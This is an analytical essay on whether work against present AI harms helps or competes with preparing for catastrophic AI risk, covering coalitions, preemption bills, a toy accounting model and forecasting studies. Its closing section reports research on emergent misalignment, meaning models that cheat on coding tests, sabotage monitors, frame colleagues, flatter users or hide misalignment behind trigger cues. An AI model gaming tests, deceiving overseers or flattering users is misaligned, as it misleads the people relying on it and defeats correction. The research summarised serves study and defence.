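Some people worry about "conflationary alliances", in which people seem to agree because they use the same words for different things. One person may say "safe AI" and mean that nobody builds a superintelligence, while another means that chatbots stop flirting with children. They can march together and then find that they want different laws. The problem also occurs within the safety movement. In the online discussion *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, one participant welcomed an open statement because it would distinguish people who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, from others grouped with them.

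Some opponents of broad coalitions have a practical reason for this worry. They think only drastic measures would help much, such as a deal with China to pause frontier development. They doubt that politicians would agree to such measures without understanding why superintelligence might be dangerous, and politicians would not learn that from a speech about deepfakes. Legislators' motives would matter far less if a modest law were enough.

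Leicht worries that a popular movement could become "an everything bagel of populist commitments", with the larger cause of opposing technology companies in general displacing safety. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstood the situation, and cited the argument over data centres' water use as an example.

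Catastrophic risk would be an easy item to drop. Leicht points out in *The Devil You Know* that David Sacks could dismiss frontier risks without offending anyone important in his party, because there were no "AI safety senators". If he had been as scornful about jobs or mental health, powerful Republicans would have objected. But this is also a reason to find allies, since a cause with no senators will not gain any by staying small. Transformer cites a poll in which the public already ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI.

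#### The dispute over the Great American AI Act

Leicht's main evidence is how safety groups responded to the Obernolte-Trahan draft. He believes the draft offered real gains for safety, but prominent groups rejected it because of preemption. One leading group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that linked preemption to murders and school shootings and did not mention what the bill would do about frontier models. Leicht attributes the groups' opposition partly to the alliance they had joined. Most of its members, he writes, "would never go for a deal that traded away preemption for narrow AI safety".

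He is probably right about those members. More than 130 organisations, including the service workers' union SEIU and the feminist group UltraViolet Action, asked Congress to reject the bill. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress, which convened the groups, says in Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* that AI has pushed minors towards suicide and created pornographic deepfakes of countless women and girls. He calls state laws "the only legal safeguards" against such threats. For someone with these priorities, freezing state laws in exchange for rules on frontier models is a bad deal even if the rules are excellent.

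It is less clear that the alliance changed what the safety groups did. Leicht gives another reason for their decision: they expected a better offer later. They may also simply care about children. *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities* (Carson, 2026), by Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, opposed the White House's own plan for preemption in April, two months before the draft appeared. It argued that the plan would stop states from protecting children from AI. Leicht also concedes that the bill would almost certainly have failed anyway, and worries more that politicians will now be afraid to propose similar compromises.

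The same kind of alliance has helped efforts to reduce catastrophic risk. In 2025 some Republicans and industry groups tried to impose a broad moratorium on state AI laws, but 99 senators voted to remove it from a spending bill. Child-safety groups and consumer advocates also opposed it, according to Biometric Update. The moratorium might well have blocked California's SB 53, so people concerned about present harms helped protect the states' power to regulate catastrophic risks.

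The two episodes suggest that a broad alliance works better for stopping a bill than for writing one. Each member could oppose the moratorium for its own reasons, but to support the draft Act, the members would have had to agree on how much protection for children or workers to give up in return for protection against a catastrophe.

One way to avoid this is for people to support the same measure for different reasons. PauseAI US welcomes people with any concern about AI as long as they support its proposals, and a pause would suit both a worker who fears for her job and a researcher who fears extinction. Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab sees a similar unity in the climate movement, whose factions disagree about tactics but all want to limit warming. Campaigners against AI-generated deepfakes and those against superintelligence do not yet share such a goal.

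Leicht would prefer many separate organisations. He praises Encode, a youth group that has made progress by combining its advocacy with legislation on child sexual abuse material. In his scheme, people would still work on present harms, but no single organisation would have to represent every cause. That answers much of the objection about coalitions, though separate groups would still compete for donors and time in Congress.

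### The mirror objection

People who work on present harms also complain that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from their work. In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged everyone to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes them comparing the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" and claiming that the idea of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors also objected that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating the discussion.

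Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) had made a fuller case in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on 30 May, the same day as the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. They argued that a malicious or careless person using AI could do the damage people feared from a rogue AI, and much sooner. They also distrusted executives who wanted to profit from AI and still "be trusted as the firefighters". They thought these executives were proposing rules that would entrench their own companies' power.

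Lazar and colleagues posed a dilemma about urgency. If the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres at once. If they thought the danger was further off and depended on an unpredictable scientific advance, harms that people could already reduce should come first. Lazar and colleagues also made a version of the preparation argument, asking why anybody should trust society to handle future AI "if we won't do the hard work" of handling today's.

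Parts of this argument are out of date. They thought critics of AI were neglecting human attackers, but the companies' cyber and biological rules now focus on those attackers. The dilemma also leaves out a danger that is a year or two away, which may be too uncertain to justify closing every data centre but too close to delay preparing for.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) depends even more on slow progress. It advises policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks because resources are limited, and supports continued work on today's misaligned models partly because it might give clues about later dangers. But this ranking assumed that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research as well as even an ordinary human technician. METR's estimate of how much AI already speeds up research inside Anthropic undercuts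 that assumption. The advice to put urgent problems first may still be sound, but it no longer justifies treating catastrophic risks as the least urgent.

#### Present harms for their own sake

A more durable version of the objection does not depend on dates. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group, bases its argument on human rights. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp accept that current accountability work and long-term safety research could inform each other. They think this breaks down when people treat existential risks as categorically more important, because a practically endless number of future people then outweighs any injustice to anyone alive today.

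They reject that calculation because they think benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of somebody's basic rights. If a tax office wrongly accuses a family of fraud, it owes them an apology and their money back, whether or not repaying them makes a pandemic less likely. Evidence that work on present harms does not help prepare for catastrophe would therefore not change their minds, since they never valued it mainly as preparation.

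They also make an argument about preparation, suggesting that human rights violations could erode democracy and that a weakened democracy might be unable to cooperate against an existential threat. They charge that longtermists systematically neglect such complicated chains of causes, but acknowledge that this claim needs empirical research. Their main reason for defending the wrongly accused family doesn't depend on either claim.

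Their objection to multiplying by future generations is weaker against preparing for a large cyberattack or an engineered epidemic, because the case for preparing can rest entirely on people alive now, as in the earlier example of a pandemic that kills a million. Someone who believes in rights can also say that those million people have a right to protection. She would still refuse to abandon the accused family, but she would have to decide how to divide a budget between helping the family and protecting the million.

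#### Whether the warnings suit large companies

Müller and Spielkamp add that long-term risks are convenient for business, because either AI remains controllable and profits are safe, or humanity dies out and profits no longer matter. This may be true of a remote extinction, but not of the risks developers track now. OpenAI, for example, has already paused its work on Astra because of cyber risk.

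In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies to the accusation that companies invented the danger to sell their products, distract the public or shut out competitors. He points out that Amodei was discussing the risk of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and that in 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei was talking about persuading rival organisations to cooperate. Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to warn about AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

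This is good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but a sincere executive can still favour rules that suit his company. Alexander's reply therefore doesn't answer Lazar and colleagues' complaint about who would gain power from regulation. Answering it requires checking who would pay for each proposed rule and who would enforce it.

### Rivals or complements

A common reply to both objections is that concern about one AI risk usually increases concern about others. Someone who reads that a chatbot has encouraged a child to harm himself may more readily believe that AI could help a terrorist. Reporters and officials who study AI models for one purpose can use what they learn for another. Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2023 article, has since said publicly that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He now thinks campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from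 each other's efforts, though they are generally reluctant to work together.

The objections rely on a kind of reasoning that people rarely apply to other subjects. Hardly anyone says that complaints about police incompetence distract from police corruption, or that a politician who wants to reform health care is neglecting climate change. Climate campaigners have used traffic fumes, an immediate nuisance, to make a distant danger easier to grasp.

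There are exceptions. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, compare causes and may conclude that a worthy one should get nothing. And people who consider a danger imaginary will think all the time spent on it is wasted. A doctor who treats asthma would reasonably be annoyed if interviewers kept asking her about evil spirits, mainly because spirits do not exist. She would not be reassured to learn that interest in them had brought asthma more publicity. Much of the talk about distraction in 2023 was likewise a disagreement about whether the catastrophic risks were real.

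Swoboda and colleagues tested the opposite objection more formally, calling it the "Distraction Argument". In their reconstruction, discussion of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does today because it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they push for self-regulation, allows companies to frame public discussion around the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

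For each effect they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. They accept that investment soared but think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk. AI executives do have great influence over policy, but so did tobacco and energy executives, who usually played down the dangers of their products. Companies' public statements also address present harms. Google's chief executive, for example, called the biased output of its Gemini image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. They also note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They conclude that the claims of distraction are largely unsupported, but allow that some distraction is possible.

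Their analysis answers the cruder forms of the objection well, though one of the authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. The evidence is from 2023 and 2024, before California passed SB 53. Politicians did keep passing laws on present harms, but they might have passed more without the talk of extinction.

Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Price thinks the managers should have listened to the engineers because seven lives were at stake, and that the editors of *Nature* had far less reason to dismiss experts who were worried about everybody's lives. He asks why people should not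 care about both AI's present harms and its catastrophic risks. He accepts that money is limited, but thinks this is a reason to study them together.

His principle is a good answer to anyone who wants to stop discussing catastrophe altogether, but it is little help to a manager with one vacancy, who may agree that both risks are serious and still have to choose between a fraud specialist and a virus specialist. Studying the risks together may avoid some duplicated effort, but neither specialist could do the other's work.

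The complements reply has a similar limit. It argues convincingly that public concern can grow on both subjects at once, and it weakens the fear that talking about present harms will make people complacent. But the people who worried about Trahan's bill already cared about both children and cyber defence. They had only one concession to trade, and they wanted different things in return.

Both the Distraction Argument and most of the replies to it are also only about whether attention to catastrophic risks reduces attention to present harms, and not about the reverse. Even if talk of extinction leaves people just as worried about biased software, a laboratory might still have to take staff off its biological team to expand its work on bias. Finding out would require checking where the new staff came from.

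## The questions that divide the positions

Whether work on present harms helps or hinders preparation for a catastrophe depends on how much of it transfers and how much other work it displaces. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes two ways one field's growth might affect a neighbouring field. If both draw on a fixed amount of money and attention, one can gain only what the other loses. But growth in one field may also convince people that the whole subject matters, so that the total increases and some of the increase reaches the other field. Häggström, a mathematician who works mostly on the AI safety side, considers which of these happens to be an empirical question.

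### A simple accounting model

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let N be the amount of work on present harms, measured in the same units as direct work on catastrophic risk, such as a year of one engineer's time. Let t be the transfer from each unit, so that t = 0.3 means it contributes three tenths as much to preparation as a unit of direct work. Let k be the direct work that each unit of N displaces, and F the direct work people would do if N were zero. Total preparation P is then

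P = F − kN + tN

Work on present harms improves preparation when t is greater than k. If F = 100, N = 20 and t = 0.3, then 6 units transfer whatever the value of k, and preparation improves when k is below 0.3.

| | k | Direct work | Transfer | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 1 | 80 | 6 | 86 |
| Separate budgets | 0 | 100 | 6 | 106 |
| Coalition that attracts five extra units of direct work | −0.25 | 105 | 6 | 111 |

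With a fixed budget, each engineer who works on present harms is one fewer working on catastrophic risk, and preparation falls from 100 to 86. If the budgets are separate, work on present harms takes nothing away from preparation and adds 6 units to it. In the coalition case, k is negative because the 20 units of work on present harms bring in supporters or donors who pay for 5 more units of direct work.

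The coalition's work is useful but may not be the best use of the money. If a donor could have spent the same 20 units on direct work, doing so would have raised preparation to 120. Someone who cares only about catastrophe should choose the coalition over direct work only if t − k is greater than 1, and here it is 0.55.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats every unit of direct work as equally valuable, but the hundredth engineer on a cyber team probably adds less than the tenth, so reassigning her loses less value than the formula implies. Transfer may also shrink as more people are added. The first few people who work on AI fraud might set up a reporting system that would also be useful in a large attack, while the next fifty only process more reports.

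The formula also ignores delays. *Even if we can't lower catastrophic risks now, we should do something*, from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes a hypothetical memo that arrives in 2050, saying that smarter-than-human AI is five years away. By then it would be too late to start training experts or building organisations that officials trust, because this takes decades. The article uses the example to argue for starting early on catastrophic risks, but delays also affect transfer. A young official who handles AI fraud today might run an emergency agency very well in 2045, but she would be little help against the botnet that Amodei fears within a year. The same work can therefore have a high t for a distant danger and a t near zero for an imminent one.

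A single value of t also leaves out the differences between cyber, biology and autonomy. Suppose k is 0.4 in both cyber and biology, but t is 0.6 in cyber, where defenders get constant practice, and zero in biology, where people learn little about deliberate attacks from everyday incidents. Work on present harms would then improve preparation for cyberattacks and weaken preparation for engineered epidemics. Anyone using the average t of 0.3 would wrongly conclude that it weakens both.

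Most importantly, the formula omits any way for work on present harms to be necessary. A government that does none of it still reaches 100, and can replace any missing transfer with more direct work. Work on present harms is necessary only if it provides some kind of preparation that direct work cannot, and experience of real incidents is the obvious candidate. Suppose nobody can raise preparation above 80 without that experience. A government that spent everything on direct work would then reach only 80, and the fixed-budget case, with 86, would be the better choice even though every unit of work on present harms displaced a full unit of direct work.

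Incidents can give campaigners opportunities that are hard to get otherwise. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* argues that gradual coalition-building is unlikely to be enough, and that campaigners should prepare for the sudden change in opinion that an AI disaster would probably cause. PauseAI agrees that the ability to exploit such a moment "has to exist before the window opens".

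But an incident can also change the minds of people who have never worked on present harms. A specialist in catastrophic risk can read the report on the Hugging Face attack without having fixed any biased software. Preparing for catastrophic risks requires work on present harms only if that work teaches lessons people can't learn without doing it themselves. This is plausible for restoring a hospital's computers in the middle of the night, which is hard to learn from a report, but much less plausible for learning that an agent may attack its own grader.

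### Three questions that evidence could answer

The size of t depends on whether technical fixes for today's models still work on more capable ones, and on whether organisations that deal with present harms gain skills and habits that would help in a catastrophe. The size of k depends on whether the two kinds of work share resources. Researchers can investigate all three questions. People also disagree about how likely and how soon a catastrophe is, and about how much present suffering counts in itself, and data alone will not settle these disagreements.

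#### Do technical fixes transfer?

Within two weeks of ChatGPT's release, users had learned to trick it into explaining how to make methamphetamine or producing racist slurs. Häggström quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who concluded at the time that people who wanted less racist AI and people who did not want AI to kill them should be on the same side, because the leading companies "do not know how to control their AIs". If both problems come from this inability, a real solution to one should help a great deal with the other, and t would be high.

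*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) finds similar overlaps in what the two fields study. Ethics researchers seeking transparency and safety researchers seeking interpretability are both trying to understand systems whose workings are hidden. Work on accountability and work on "scalable oversight" both concern how people can reliably supervise complex systems.

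A shared problem may still need different solutions. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared the vocabulary of AI safety and AI ethics papers. Most methods for reverse-engineering a network's internal workings, making a model forget what it has learned, or monitoring its written reasoning appeared only in safety papers. Ethics papers were almost alone in discussing how software manages workers and the gap between how fair a system is and how fair people think it is. A rejected loan applicant, for example, needs a reason she can challenge, which a map of the network's circuits would not give her. But comparing vocabulary only shows what researchers write about, and a field might have ignored a method that would work well on its own problems.

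*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that most measures against present or catastrophic harms are neutral or helpful for the other kind. It makes an exception for solutions that work now but would not scale. A filter that blocks a list of offensive words may satisfy today's customers but do nothing about a model that can hide its intentions. The filter would not help the company prepare for catastrophic risks, and relying on it would make preparation worse. Which fixes a company chooses therefore matters more than the average effect of all fixes.

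#### Does organisational practice transfer?

In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, the law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue that preparing for catastrophic AI risks requires work on present harms. Their main examples are legal. Once a country has a law on present harms, legislators can amend it to cover new dangers more easily than they can pass a new one. If the law requires officials to inspect models before release, they may also notice a dangerous one. Red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, can check for abusive output and also reveal how easily people can manipulate the model and how much dangerous information it contains.

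An inspection office is probably easier to expand than to create. But an office set up to look for discrimination would still have to hire other specialists to test for biological risks. Much of what carried over would then be a legal power to inspect, which a country could also have created directly.

Some sceptics make a much stronger claim, which Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct as the "Argument from Human Frailty". On this argument, AI can cause a catastrophe only if people are careless, malicious or foolish in designing, using or regulating it. Society already has good reasons to reduce such failings. Doing so will also prevent the catastrophe, so there is little need to spend much on studying AI takeovers.

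Swoboda and colleagues raise several objections. Researchers working separately might each behave sensibly and still create a danger when somebody combines their results. A defender could call the careless combination a human failing, but if every disaster counts as one, the argument can't be used to decide which failings to correct. Identifying those failings may require studying the scenarios that defenders of the argument dismiss. People may also be unable to overcome their limitations well enough.

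The objection about guidance is persuasive even for less extreme risks. OpenAI made a human error when it underestimated the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but a general campaign against carelessness would not have corrected it, because the company needed better tests of the model.

The claim is strongest where the present concern and the possible catastrophe are nearly the same. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which is sceptical of extinction by superintelligence, argues that working on present concerns would also counter longer-term risks. One of those concerns is military misuse, such as building a flawed AI system into nuclear strike technology. Keeping unreliable software away from nuclear weapons is direct work on catastrophic risk, so evidence that it helps prevent catastrophe is not evidence that less directly related work, such as correcting a hiring program,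 would help too.

#### Do they share resources?

Häggström found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, and that safety researchers hardly ever objected to ethicists' work. He had expected both camps to accuse each other of stealing attention. That was in 2024, before the disputes over preemption and broad coalitions gave safety advocates more to complain about. Which side complains is also poor evidence about k, because a laboratory can move staff from one team to another without anyone objecting in print.

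Whether k can be negative depends on what a coalition's new supporters do later. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab published a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, reading about human extinction made people least willing to act, with a score of 14 out of 100. Campaigns about other harms may therefore reach people who would not respond to talk of extinction. But someone who joins a campaign against deepfakes adds to direct work only if she later also supports measures against catastrophe. In the coalition example, 20 units of work on present harms had to produce five units of direct work, and the trial did not measure any such effect.

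New supporters may also push for outdated measures. Leicht points out that a movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level of ability would be making an unworkable demand today. He thinks a popular movement cannot change its demands in a week, as a small group of specialists can.

### How likely and how soon

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about extinction from AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were "superforecasters" with unusually good records of prediction. The two groups spent eight weeks considering each other's arguments. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's case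 well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring them closer together. The answer to one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap on average. Both groups cared about whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations of such abilities would change their estimates.

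The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The worried group gave a median 40% chance that within a thousand years AI would cause human extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, and the sceptics gave 30%. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Timing was therefore a large part of the disagreement, though the groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond.

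The study was small, and its organisers chose participants because they disagreed. It also preceded the break-ins of 2026 and provides little evidence about smaller catastrophes, such as a cyberattack costing hundreds of billions of dollars, which someone who dismisses the risk of extinction could still expect. In the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as a human in most fields) was too far away to be worth worrying about. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements.

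More data would narrow these disagreements but might not end them. In the 2023 study, the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived. Those starting points affect how much weight a person gives each new incident.

### How much present suffering counts in itself

With the fixed budget in the example, work on present harms reduced preparation by 14 units, but it also helped people. Whether that was worth it depends on how much those 14 units would have lowered the chance of a catastrophe, and on how much the people who were helped matter compared with those who might die later. Someone who shares Müller and Spielkamp's view of rights may accept the loss even if she agrees with every number in the table.

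*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) offers some evidence that values play only a small part in arguments about AI. The researchers used language models to extract the premises behind 1,943 conclusions about AI in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for where their reasoning diverged. On existential risk, 40.1% of the root disagreements were about causes, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about facts and 11.1% about values. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

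Values mattered more in the debate about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who makes them, argued that they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman, in a separate interview, did not dispute such results but thought contact with other people was preferable. Measuring loneliness further would not settle their disagreement. Values were less prominent in the debate about another nearer harm, the effect on jobs, where they accounted for 6.7% of the root disagreements and forecasts for nearly half.

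All of this comes from one podcast. A more serious limitation for the dispute over priorities is that Koçak and colleagues, who paired people who disagreed about how bad a particular risk was, did not ask anyone how much protection against one risk they would give up to reduce another. Differences in values would matter most in answering that question.

### Would agreement about the risks end the quarrel?

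Erich Grunewald, a researcher in AI governance whose 2023 study Häggström cites, examined several kinds of evidence and found little sign that attention to extinction risk had distracted people from present harms. He also concluded that the question of distraction was not very important, arguing that people would stop disagreeing about it if they agreed on how large the risks were.

This fits much of the dispute in 2023, when critics such as Meredith Whittaker dismissed existential risk as a "ghost story". Häggström also treats whether the risk is real as a core issue, and spends the longest part of his essay arguing that it is.

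But people can agree about the risks and still disagree about priorities. Two planners who accept every number in the accounting example may choose differently because one gives more weight to people who are suffering now. Others may disagree about k. Masley, a blogger who is very worried about advanced AI, doubts that the popular backlash against data centres will do much for safety on its own, though he thinks it could lead more people to take AI seriously. He says people often ask why he doesn't go along with the backlash's misconceptions for the sake of AI safety. He and some of those people may fear the same catastrophe equally and disagree only about whether the backlash helps to prevent it.

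People can also agree on what to do while disagreeing sharply about the risks. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a joint essay by Narayanan and Kapoor and their opponents. The opponents include Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about the rapid rise of superintelligence. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect AI to transform the world within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change, like the spread of electricity. Both groups still want independent audits, whistleblower protections, more technical expertise in government and more research on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend).

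The two groups agree less about how much depends on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor see it as helpful but expect other ways of controlling AI to provide much of the protection. Kokotajlo's group expects those other controls to fail as systems become superhuman, which would make alignment essential. If a government had to cut either alignment research or the other safeguards, the two groups would probably give opposite advice because they disagree about the risks.

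## Whether fixes for today's model failures carry over to more capable models

Suppose a company finds that its chatbot flatters people because training rewarded the answers users liked. When it builds a more capable model, it still has the diagnosis that rewarding approval can produce flattery. It may also have a method it can reuse, such as a test for flattery or a training recipe. And it might hope that the honesty it trained into the chatbot will last when the chatbot gets more training and starts to work as an agent. Trained behaviour that lasted would be the most valuable of the three, because the company wouldn't have to repeat the work, but the evidence that this happens is the weakest.

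### From bad code to broader misbehaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving the finished model extra training on a narrow set of examples. In the examples, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with security flaws, without any warning. The model then began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this spread of misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

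The main test consisted of eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, and 65% when the questions resembled coding tasks. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, nor did models trained on the same flawed code when the users in the examples had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues suspected that flawed code causes misalignment only when it implies a malicious assistant.

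In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reward hacking. They told models about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in the prompt or by training them on invented articles about the tricks. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. A model could earn the reward by, for instance, ending its program before any test had run. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved on six unrelated evaluations, including tests of whether they would disrupt a monitor or frame a colleague.

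This is the best experimental support for the argument that present and catastrophic harms share causes. A coding assistant that fakes a passing test does the programmer a small harm, and if the model's developer stops the faking, that might also prevent much worse harm.

Outsiders could not check the result directly because they had neither Claude's weights nor Anthropic's training tasks. A team at the UK AI Security Institute therefore rebuilt the experiment with four open models (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). The team easily reproduced the cheating. When the prompt described the tricks and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them in most versions of the training.

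The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. Averaged over the six evaluations, the worst models trained with such prompts misbehaved 4% to 6.4% of the time. Those that had learned the tricks from invented articles misbehaved 5.7% to 12.8% of the time, but one evaluation accounts for most of this. In one run, the small model Olmo 7B framed a colleague in 65% of attempts but misbehaved in 5.5% or fewer on the other evaluations. Its control model, trained the same way but without the chance to cheat, also became slightly more misaligned. When the team combined the articles with the prompts, misbehaviour fell significantly in the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B.

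Other experiments confirm that bad behaviour can spread, though not always evenly. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that learned reward hacking carried over to unfamiliar domains even in weak models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour, from flattery to help with weapons. Control models trained on the same questions with good answers hardly changed, so the bad answers caused the effect, not the extra training. But models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, so a good result on one kind of misbehaviour is little evidence of a good result on another.

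*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) can explain some of this unevenness. The researchers measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, the model gave more malicious answers to closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the same content in another format, such as by turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that the original model's internal activity partly predicts which questions will get misaligned answers.

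Some researchers hoped to find a single "direction", a pattern of internal activity they could remove from any misaligned model to correct its behavior. Li and colleagues took such a direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice, which then became more misaligned.

The evidence therefore gives developers good reason to expect that rewarding cheating in one part of training may cause problems elsewhere. They can fix the tasks that reward cheating, however capable the next model is, but they don't have enough evidence to assume that the problems will look the same inside that model.

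### Fixes that hide the problem

Anthropic's researchers also tried to repair the models that had learned to cheat. Ordinary safety training, in which feedback teaches a model to behave well in conversation, removed all of the misalignment on tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained on tests in which the models worked as agents. Someone who tested the models only in chat would have missed the remaining misalignment, which is the part that matters for autonomy risk.

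Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is allowed, worked better. The model still learns to cheat, but without breaking any rules, much as bluffing in poker does not make someone a liar. The technique reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic began using it to train Claude.

Dubiński and colleagues then asked whether such fixes remove misalignment or only hide it. In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 80% of them harmless and 20% for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. It also gave none when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

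They found the same pattern with insecure code. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to ordinary questions and to the same questions with a cue from the training data, such as an instruction to answer in the form of code.

| Attempted fix | Model | Ordinary questions | With a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix the bad code with harmless conversations (20% bad code) | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
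| Train on 10,000 harmless conversations afterwards | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Have users ask for the bad code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

Training on harmless conversations afterwards came close to a real repair, but testers would find the remaining failures only if they guessed the right cue, and some cues are hard to guess. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an inoculation prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a prompt. They did so nearly every time when given the inoculation prompt again, and some did so even when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

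These were small fine-tuning experiments, and Anthropic's version of inoculation may leave less misalignment behind. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers, as models do in reinforcement learning, the inoculation prompt triggered misalignment in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when it learned from another model's. Including written reasoning in the training data also lowered the rate, from 18.4% to 3.1% in DeepSeek-V3.1.

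A repair can also look quicker than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on risky financial advice seemed to recover after only 40 examples of good advice, and further training on bad advice did not misalign it again. But the good answers in the training data were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the repaired model again.

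Two other studies tried to protect a model before it learned to cheat. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gave the open model gpt-oss-20b "character training", meant to instil rules or values, and then rewarded it for cheating on programming tasks. The character training did not stop it from cheating on new tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The documents were meant to work like an inoculation prompt, but the wider misalignment still followed when the model learned to cheat.

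Good behaviour trained into a model thus often disappears when the model is used in a new setting or trained further. Developers make models more capable partly by giving them more reinforcement learning, so this seriously weakens the hope that a well-behaved chatbot will become a well-behaved agent.

### What OpenAI changed after the flattering GPT-4o

Fixing a present harm can also change a company's procedures, which then apply to every later model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

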